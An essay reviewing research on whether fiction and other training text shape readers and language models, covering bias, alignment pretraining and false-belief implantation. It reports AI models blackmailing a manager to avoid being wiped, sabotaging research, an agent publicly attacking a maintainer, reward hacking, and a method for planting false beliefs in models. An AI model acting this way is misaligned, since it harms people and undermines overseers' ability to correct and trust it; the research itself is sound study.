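A book may also do harm that the person who chose it never noticed. The philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend make this argument about prejudice in *Learning Implicit Biases from Fiction* (2022). They begin with Carroll's suggestion that Stowe changed white readers' feelings in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* by linking black characters with loving families. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it keeps appearing with something they already like or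 dislike. But following James Baldwin's criticism of the novel, they argue that readers learned to like Uncle Tom for his humility toward white people. A reader could finish the book hating slavery and expecting black people to be meek.

So conditioning can make readers better or worse, and Goffin and Friend think it more often makes them worse. Most classics reflect the outlook of the dominant group. In *Jane Eyre*, Charlotte Brontë associates Bertha Mason's dark looks and Jamaican birth with sensuality and savagery. Authors who reject prejudice may still pass it on. Goffin and Friend describe a 2009 study of eleven television series, some with black actors playing doctors and scientists. White actors' body language toward them was often subtly unfriendly, and viewers who saw such scenes picked up the bias. If, as Bloom says, people empathize more readily with their own group, fiction that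 increases empathy may also increase favoritism.

Carroll argued that audiences can resist a story that conflicts with what they already believe. Goffin and Friend reply that people can't resist an influence they don't notice, and that resistance can be biased. For example, viewers forgive violent male characters such as Tony Soprano more easily than violent female ones.

Goffin and Friend make a good case that fiction can increase bias, but their claim that it usually does is less secure. That claim depends on which books people read and how strongly each affects them, which nobody has measured. The television study was about actors' gestures, so its results may not apply to novels. Wimmer and colleagues' estimate for judgments of outgroups, though imprecise, leaned toward benefit. Goffin and Friend expect the harm to be small, because people learn the same biases from their families, schools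 and everyone around them. By the same reasoning, a novel that opposes those biases will probably reduce them only a little. Ang's results suggest that an extremely popular film can be an exception.

A teacher therefore can't rely on a novel's theme when choosing it, even if her values are excellent. She would do better to find out how the book affects readers. (People who choose training text for language models face the same problem.) Her values would still determine which effects she wanted, just as a doctor's idea of health determines what counts as a cure, but she would have a reason to recommend the book besides agreeing with it.

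## Whether models take on the conduct they read about

Keen assumes that reading and acting are separate when she explains why readers feel so much and do so little. A reader can weep over *Hard Times* and then go to work as if nothing had happened, or give up on page 40. A language model in training can't quit partway or carry on unaffected, because each passage slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that later produce its answer to a user or its next step in a task. No feeling has to turn into a decision to help, so the gap between feeling and acting that worries Keen doesn't exist in that form.

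But shared parameters are not enough to make a model behave like the characters in its training text. A model trained on a thousand detective stories in which butlers poison their employers may only get better at predicting what butlers do in such stories. For the stories to affect its conduct, training has to connect their characters with the role the model plays when it works for someone, usually that of a helpful assistant. Even then, the model may give better answers to questions about right and wrong without acting any better.

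A model can also read a story in its prompt after training, somewhat as a person would. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new conversation starts without the story. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that long exposure to dark first-person narratives made models' replies more cynical, hostile and manipulative, and less empathetic. The change was mostly in tone, since the models often still answered test questions correctly and kept to their developers' rules. The experiments that follow changed the parameters.

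### Training on text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), mostly from web pages, and varied only what the text contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including descriptions of hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% extra text written by other language models. AI systems deceived people or seized power in one set of these documents, and faced the same temptations but behaved well in the other. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, passages of science fiction and film plots.

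The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers and users want. For example, one question asks an AI designing its successor whether to make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written extra documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503.

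| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| The same, added only in the last 1% of training | 74% | 68% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| The same, added only in the last 1% of training | 1% | 1% |

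Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The effect of the bad examples is harder to judge, because each question had two options and a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned one half the time. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had become less consistent rather than worse, though this can't explain the 74%.

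The effect of the good examples also lasted through further training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models on the same set of more than two million example conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were then told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had learned from the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had learned from ordinary text. Models differ from human readers here, because lasting change is the step between reading a novel and acting well for which the evidence about people is weakest.

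However, the models only picked a letter, A or B. Which texts a model was trained on made little difference to its answers on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The documents seem to have taught the models how an AI should behave in a crisis, without giving them a generally better character.

### Novels with a well-behaved machine

Tice and colleagues also tried something closer to literature, using 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories averaged about 169,000 tokens each, as long as novels. Another set contained 28,872 shorter stories, in which an entity named only by a special symbol acts on a list of good principles.

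Both sets were much less effective than the documents written for the purpose, and Tice and colleagues describe the results as negative. They suggest that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, so it contains little information about how the AI behaves. Its situations also seldom resemble those in the test. Models of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a decision about a successor AI.

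The model trained on stories about the unnamed entity behaved better when the researchers told it that it was that entity. It then made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This suggests that it had learned how the character behaves without applying that to "an AI assistant". But the comparison overstates the stories' effect, because the researchers had also removed most other discussion of AI from the story-trained model's training text, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

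Of these experiments, the one using the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* comes closest to testing human literary fiction, but it tests the effect of the added companion more than that of Twain's writing. None of them trained a model on literary fiction as people wrote it and then measured the model's conduct. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) did use human-written novels, taken from a self-publishing website. It compared a model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and the novels, each on two billion words. Adding the novels improved the model's predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, and its ability to identify who is who in a text. So fiction can teach a model something about people that an encyclopedia teaches less well, but the study did not measure the model's conduct.

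Researchers could run the missing experiment by training one copy of a model on several thousand novels like *Middlemarch* and another on histories and biographies of the same total length, then testing both in the same way. That would also answer Posner's question about whether literature teaches more than history does.

### From a character to the assistant

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied the gap between characters and the assistant most directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why some Claude models had behaved badly in a simulated company. In one test, the AI reads emails showing that a manager is having an affair and is about to have the AI wiped. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

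Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They think it had probably learned from science fiction what a threatened AI does. They found some support for this in a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seems to have depended partly on playing a character called Claude.

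If bad stories caused the bad behavior, better ones might reduce it. The researchers had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document describing the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Training on these stories and a large set of documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Some of that reduction may come from the larger amount of training text, which the researchers expect to help by itself. They are also unsure which feature of the stories matters. Many were meant to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI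 might have worked.

These results seem much more favorable to fiction than those from the rewritten novels. The Anthropic stories averaged only about 2,500 tokens and described the AI's decisions and its reasons for them, while the AI in *Huckleberry Finn* was a companion in someone else's adventure. These differences may explain why the stories worked and the novels did not, but the teams also used different models, training methods and tests, so we can't tell from this comparison.

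Even after the training, the models' answers to "what does Claude think?" differed from their answers to "what do you think?" Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model still isn't fully attached to the character. Similarly, a student may be able to say exactly what Dorothea Brooke would do about a needy neighbor but intend to do something different herself.

In other experiments, training has changed models' conduct more broadly than anyone intended. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) defines one such effect, emergent misalignment, as broad but uneven misalignment that results from narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to write insecure computer code might start giving malicious advice about other things. The effect, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025, suggests that a model can learn from a few bad acts what kind of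 character it is playing. Tice and colleagues found that their good documents did not protect a model against it.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a milder case. The researchers told each model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor, and trained it on first-person reactions that reflected a belief such as "I am worthless". The models then chose statements of that belief more often than chance in every other role the researchers tried. They were also 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the opposite belief. But they still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. It would be useful to know whether third-person narration, which many novels use, has the same effect.

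A model is distinct from the characters it reads about, but training can lead it to take on their conduct. The results so far suggest that this happens most easily when the character is an AI, has the model's own name or speaks as "I". Most characters in human novels are not AIs and don't share the model's name, though some do speak as "I".

### Stated values and acts

A model that has learned to endorse kindness may still not act kindly, and several researchers have tried to measure the difference. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. They separately asked each model to choose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. When the setting was work in India, for instance,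 one model rejected social power as a value but chose the action in which it made decisions for the team and held everyone to its own deadlines.

The choice contradicted the statement in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. These low rates are weak evidence of consistency, because the models agreed with most of the values, and a model that always chose the agreeing action would also have matched its statements most of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a model's rejections of values matched its choices. The models scored between 0.18 and 0.56, while random answers would score about 0.3.

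GPT-4o-mini had the best score of them. Its figures imply that when it agreed with a value, it chose against that value only about 7% of the time. When it rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about half the time, so its rejections hardly predicted its choices.

Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the test. A language model wrote the actions, and people from the countries concerned judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. If about one action in eight doesn't properly express its value, even a perfectly consistent model would sometimes appear to contradict itself. The models are also old, but *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar gap in ten more recent ones, whose answers to a standard questionnaire about values corresponded only modestly to their choices in concrete scenarios. The same was true of the people in that study, so this gap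 gives no reason to expect less from training a model on stories than from giving them to a person.

More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that the experimental models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution's values also resorted to blackmail less. This doesn't show that the values caused the better conduct, since more training of the same kind could have improved both the answers and the conduct.

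Their tests are also closer to real acts than a choice between A and B, because the model reads emails and decides for itself what to send. This difference matters more now that people let models work unsupervised. Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

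### Iago and Cordelia

Posner's objection that understanding people doesn't make anyone treat them well applies almost exactly to pretraining. For each word in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that word. If it gave the next word of one of Iago's lies a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave 0.05, the penalty is about 3. The same formula applies when Cordelia refuses to flatter her father, because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker is good. A model that predicted Cordelia's lines perfectly and Iago's badly would therefore have more to learn from Iago's.

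Pretraining therefore produces a model that can continue the speech of either. Later training and the instructions in a prompt affect which one the user gets. For example, Tice and colleagues' model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 41% of the time when told only that it was an AI assistant, and 34% when told it was a helpful, honest and harmless one. Kutasov and colleagues found that instructing Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals made it behave worse.

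A model's goodwill has to come from something other than reading, and Posner says the same of human readers. Nussbaum wants readers to learn concern for others before they turn to novels, but developers usually reverse the order, training a model on nearly all its text before teaching it how to treat people.

Reading about bad conduct may even improve a model's behavior. After the further training, the model that had learned from documents about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for later training to remove. The documents about good behavior, which worked best, also often describe an AI that considers the wrong action before rejecting it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after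 further training was about 42%, so such reading can also do lasting harm.

### Models trained on old books

Posner's list of what the classics contain suggests that a model trained on old books, with little selection, would not be especially moral. Several groups have built such models, mostly to study history. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts and can offend people.

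Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgments with those of a modern model, GPT-5.5. They had both models complete sentences based on twelve questions from old opinion surveys, and the completions took opposite sides on ten. Talkie's completions described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful because such differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

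The researchers chose questions on which moral opinion is contested, so the two models would probably disagree less often about morality in general. The models also differ in more than their training text, since GPT-5.5 is far more capable and has had extensive modern training. Yakura and colleagues point out that a fairer comparison would use the twin of talkie that Levine and colleagues built from modern web text. Some of talkie's own later training was also modern. Its makers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach it conversation, but they also had a Claude model judge its replies.

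Smaller models show the same tendency. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column, and one produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. These are single samples, and the phrase invited the prejudice, but they show that the model had learned it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained on premodern Chinese texts reproduces their views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

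These models are not samples of past opinion, because the people who wrote and published were not typical of their time. *Chronologic* (2026) also questions whether a model of old texts is a model of the minds that wrote them. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie's verdicts agreed with the oldest available polls on only five of eight questions, and those polls were all taken after 1930.

These models also don't show what great literature does, because little of their training text is great literature. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the model whose training text comes closest to a well-stocked library. That text consists of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's collections, but the books include law and science as well as novels, and the published tests cover the model's knowledge and language skills.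 A much smaller model called Mr. Chatterbox, which the programmer Simon Willison has written about, learned only from 28,035 nineteenth-century books. The prejudices of talkie and the Polish models suggest that wide reading alone is no reason to expect either model to have better morals than its sources.

Yakura and colleagues were mainly interested in talkie's users. In their experiment with 240 participants, those who talked to talkie came to think less of the morals of a century ago, but they were not significantly more likely than those who talked to GPT-5.5 to say they had reconsidered their own values. Posner might have expected this result, given how calmly people read the *Iliad*.

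### Choosing what a model reads

If a model learns the values of an earlier time from old books, someone has to choose the text or correct its effects afterwards, so Posner's argument about selection applies. In the Anthropic experiments, the values came from the people who chose the text, as Posner would expect. Anthropic wrote a constitution describing what it wanted Claude to be like and had a model write stories to match. Nobody expected the stories to reveal a value missing from the constitution.

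The stories still changed what the models did. Posner's argument defeats the hope that developers can learn from literature which values a model should have. It doesn't count against using stories to pass on values the developers have already chosen, just as it doesn't count against a parent using a fable to teach a child not to lie. But the same method would work equally well for developers with bad values, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge.

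It is less clear that the text needs to be fiction. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation like those in the tests and did the right thing. This reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more of the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers value stories because a narrator can likewise explain a character's reasons as well as describe his actions. This gives some support to Nussbaum, who admires Henry James for much the same thing.

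But the most efficient text they found was a set of conversations, with no story, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. About three million tokens of these conversations helped as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. So far, developers have more reason to train models on good advice than on novels.

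## Whether models absorb the errors and biases of stories

Models learn from many novels, even though developers may have little reason to use novels to teach them good conduct. *Generative AI & Fictionality* cites Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training text of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Currie worries that human readers believe things a novelist made up, and Bloom worries that empathy leads people to favor some sufferers over others. A model could pick up either fault from its training text.

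### Hogwarts and toothbrushes

Language models are good at telling famous fiction from fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether 24 well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, were real or fictional, and asked the same about real counterparts such as Eton College. Counting only those two answers, the model gave "real" an average probability of 0.2% for the fictional things and 99.4% for the real ones. The average was also low, at 0.8%, for names the model could not have seen before because the researchers had made them up, such as the Ondari River.

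This is reassuring, but Currie worries about what readers learn from fiction about the real world. Human readers also know that Hogwarts doesn't exist, but readers of *The Kidnapping* took away real-world claims, such as that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums. A model can learn that Hogwarts is fictional from the many web pages that say so, but hardly anyone writes a page to correct a remark by a minor character.

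*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about fictional cities and drugs as neither true nor false. This makes sense for invented places like Hogwarts, but novels also imply things about the real world, such as gums, Anne Boleyn or marriage, and these claims are true or false. The question is whether a model comes to assert them.

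### Giving a model a false belief

The closest experiments use invented documents instead of novels. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that nobody is testing it, so they have studied how to bring this about. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried it with 24 false claims. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right figure is about 350°F. The experiment went like this:

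1. The researchers started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model wrote thousands of documents that fitted this description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
3. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They gave the model tasks in which the claim would matter, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
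5. They challenged the belief. In one test they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.
6. They examined the model's internal activity for signs that it represented the claim as false.

The model absorbed most of the claims. It used them in its work without prompting and defended them in argument, sometimes citing supporting details from the invented world. It also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English. It held claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

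A model that was given the false claim in its prompt, rather than trained on it, also used the claim in its work. But it often abandoned the claim when challenged, as someone might drop a pretense.

Researchers often test whether a model believes a claim with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that standard probes misclassified false claims in the prompt as true, just as they did false claims trained into the model, so this error is weak evidence of belief. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates the internal activity into words. When the original Qwen model read a false claim in its prompt, an average of 0.53 of the ten most prominent words were terms such as "false" or "wrong", compared with 0.007 for a true claim. In models trained on documents supporting a false claim, the figure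 for that claim was 0.006, so by this measure the models treated it as true.

### Labels and make-believe

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would protect the model. They began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were wrong, and a third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the model's belief in the most outlandish claims but made little or no difference to the plausible ones. Yet the model easily identified such documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Marsh and Fazio's students were no better protected, relying on stories just as much after a warning.

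The researchers had more success when they turned the material into conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not assert the claims. A similar instruction at the top of documents considerably reduced the model's belief in the claims but did not always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training on conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

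This is close to Currie's distinction between imagining and believing, and it suggests that training can keep the two apart in a model as long as something marks the exercise as make-believe. Novels in pretraining come with no instruction to pretend, but they may be recognizable as fiction, since a novel usually reads like one from the first page. The experimenters' documents read like news and textbooks apart from the notice. Each false claim also appeared in 40,000 documents, while a novelist may put a street in the wrong place only once. An error in a single novel probably has little effect on a model, but one repeated in thousands of novels is more likely to be absorbed.

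Training a model on one falsehood may also make it more likely to accept unfamiliar ones. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false claim, and then repeated the test with Hogwarts and the Ondari River. The copies gave the made-up names a 34% probability of being real, up from 0.8%. The probability rose only to 6% for famous fiction and stayed the same for real things.

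An implanted belief may not affect a model's behavior as a real one would. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment in models that learn reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a good score). The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. If the model had fully absorbed this idea, learning to reward hack should not have made it behave badly in other ways, but the documents did not prevent this.

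### Comparing many authors

A person reading *Bring Up the Bodies* may know little else about Anne Boleyn. A large model has probably also learned from histories of the Tudor court, and it has probably learned about the Pacific war from veterans' memoirs as well as from the novel *The Thin Red Line*. So it has much of what it would need to check novelists against better sources.

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for checking claims, though. The model learns to continue both Iago's speeches and Cordelia's, and it likewise learns what both novelists and historians say about Boleyn. Its answer to a user then depends partly on which kind of text the question resembles. Later training to answer like a careful expert should help. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim or the one whose source looks more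 trustworthy. Preferring trustworthy-looking sources would favor historians over novelists, but preferring frequent claims would favor whatever writers repeat most.

How often a claim appears in fiction is a good guide to its truth only if the writers are independent. If 101 novelists each judge a matter independently, with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow the same convention, the majority is right only when the convention is, so the other hundred novels add no evidence beyond the first.

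Novelists follow conventions. In detective stories, the cornered murderer often explains how he did it, because readers want to know. Writers would include this scene whether or not real murderers behaved that way, so how often it appears is not evidence that they do. *Generative AI & Fictionality* mentions a more worrying convention, that romance novels almost always stereotype men and women. Romance was one of the popular genres among the seven thousand novels OpenAI used to train its first GPT model.

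Nonfiction can correct a fictional convention if it covers the same subject, as trial reports do for murderers. It helps least with the private workings of a mind like that of Henry James's Adam Verver, the subject on which Currie most doubts novelists. Memoirists may understand such things no better than James did, and some of them learned how to describe their feelings from novels.

### How a bias could pass without the feeling

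A language model could acquire the bias that Bloom objects to in affective empathy without feeling any empathy, and it is at best unclear whether models feel anything.

People who feel more for one child than for a million show it in their writing. Charities describe a single child before asking for money, and novelists follow one family through a war. In such writing, generous words tend to appear more often after a child's story than after a table of figures. A model that predicts text well will learn this pattern even without the feelings that caused it, and the pattern can then affect its answer when someone asks how much to give.

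Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models for the identifiable victim effect, using versions of the experiments with Rokia and with the eight sick children. Each model had an imaginary five dollars and chose how much to donate. On average, the models gave $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 to victims described by statistics, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. That is bigger than the recent replications with people would lead one to expect. But the average hides large differences between models, as these nine show:

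| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

Newer models were not consistently less biased. Among those from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 clearly favored the identified child over the statistical victims, while Claude Opus 4.6 treated them almost equally. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, favored the statistical victims. Some of the models that resisted the effect may have recognized a famous experiment, since nearly all of them could define the effect when asked. New stories with unfamiliar names would be a better test.

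A comparison of two versions of Llama 3 70B suggests that most of the bias was already there after pretraining. The gap was $0.99 in the Instruct version and $0.86 in the version without the later training that makes models helpful. Raiyan argues that this later training amplifies the bias, because the effect was 1.38 standard deviations with it and only 0.47 without it, but the standardized effect grew mainly because the trained model's answers varied less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of other cognitive biases in models, also traces them mainly to pretraining, with fine-tuning as a lesser influence.

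### Reasoning and numbers

Bloom's remedy is reasoned compassion, and Raiyan's experiments tested something like it. Telling the models to reason step by step increased the bias from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, perhaps because they used the extra steps to elaborate on the child's story. But telling them to consider lives saved per dollar eliminated the bias and raised donations to the statistical victims from $2.83 to $3.23. Bloom needed this result, and Small and colleagues did not find it in people, whose calculations only made them less generous to Rokia. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because an instruction to count lives more or less gives the model the answer.

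A lesson about the bias toward identified victims backfired, lowering donations to statistical victims by about 18 cents and leaving donations to identified children unchanged. In the original experiment with people, the lesson had instead reduced giving to the identified child.

The models also didn't give more when there were more victims. When Raiyan told them the full story of one sick child, they gave $3.60, and when the story covered eight, they gave $3.59. In another experiment they gave an average of $3.29 when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million. Five dollars may buy the same amount of food in either crisis, so a donor has no obvious reason to give more to the larger one, but that doesn't explain why the models gave less.

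Models may do better when they can see the alternatives together. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models ranked outcomes such as saving people of various religions. In one ranking, the three most preferred outcomes each saved a thousand people and the three least preferred each saved one. But a model's preferences in such a ranking may not influence what it does, as the paper's title suggests. In Raiyan's experiment, models that had to divide five dollars between Rokia and a fund for millions still gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

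*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a related pattern for money. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Their ratings grew roughly as a power of the amount, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37 in the nine models that had been through later training. £12 is 60 times £0.20, but the most sensitive of these models would rate it only about 4.5 times as strongly (60^0.37 ≈ 4.5), and the least sensitive would rate the two almost the same. Nobody has shown that models treat deaths as they treat pounds, but if they do, advice that follows such ratings will give too little weight to large numbers of deaths.

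### Favoring one's own side

The preference for one's own group was the best-supported part of Bloom's case about people. Models show it too, though it depends heavily on circumstances. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hu and colleagues that language models show social identity biases like those of humans. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) reports the same tendency in ten Chinese models. Models that had only been pretrained were especially negative about outgroups, and training them to follow instructions partly reduced this negativity.

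In Raiyan's experiment on distance, the models gave an average of $4.08 to identified victims in places such as the United States and $3.80 to those in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. Much of this gap came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 and $2.76 respectively. The rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* hint at the opposite preference. Two models ranked saving sixty people in Yemen near the top, and one of them ranked saving a single person in Finland or the United Kingdom near the bottom. This evidence is weak because the outcomes differ in number as well as place.

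*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes a test in which eight language-model agents, split into two groups with meaningless names, handed out points for ten rounds. When agents could give points without losing any of their own, the label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favoritism. When the points came out of their own, favoritism fell to about 2 points out of 10. What the agents had seen their group do then mattered more than the label. In all 15 models, favoritism roughly vanished if the group had a record of treating everyone equally, and reversed if it had a record of favoring the other group.

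Absorbing errors and biases from stories looks more like the effect of the Rwandan radio drama, which changed listeners' beliefs about how people around them behaved, than like Bloom's spotlight. Novels also show how groups treat outsiders, so they might teach a model either fairness or favoritism.

### Isolating fiction as the cause

These studies of bias do not show that fiction is responsible. Pretraining text also contains charity appeals, newspaper stories and arguments between strangers, all of which could teach a model to favor a named child or its own side. Little research has tested whether fiction has this effect. *Generative AI & Fictionality* compared models trained with and without novels but did not measure their beliefs or biases. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar comparison in Norwegian. Adding fiction lowered a model's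 average score by 1.4%, while adding nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%, though the fiction also made the model's writing more varied. These scores are little evidence of whether the model learned to treat claims in the fiction as true.

The missing experiment on conduct, which would train one copy of a model on novels and another on histories and biographies, would also help here. Researchers would need a third copy trained on textbooks that tell no stories. They would also need to train each version a few times, because chance differences in training can change a model's biases.

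To test Currie's worry, researchers could plant the same false but plausible claims in the novels used to train some copies and in the biographies used to train others. If models absorb false claims from fiction as readily as from biography, both sets of copies should assert them about equally often. To test Bloom's worry, researchers could give every copy new stories and ask it to divide money between a named child and a large group. If fiction teaches the bias, the copies trained on novels should favor the child most. If they favor the child no more than the copies trained on biographies do, but both sets favor the child more than the copies trained on textbooks, the cause would be storytelling in general, including true stories.
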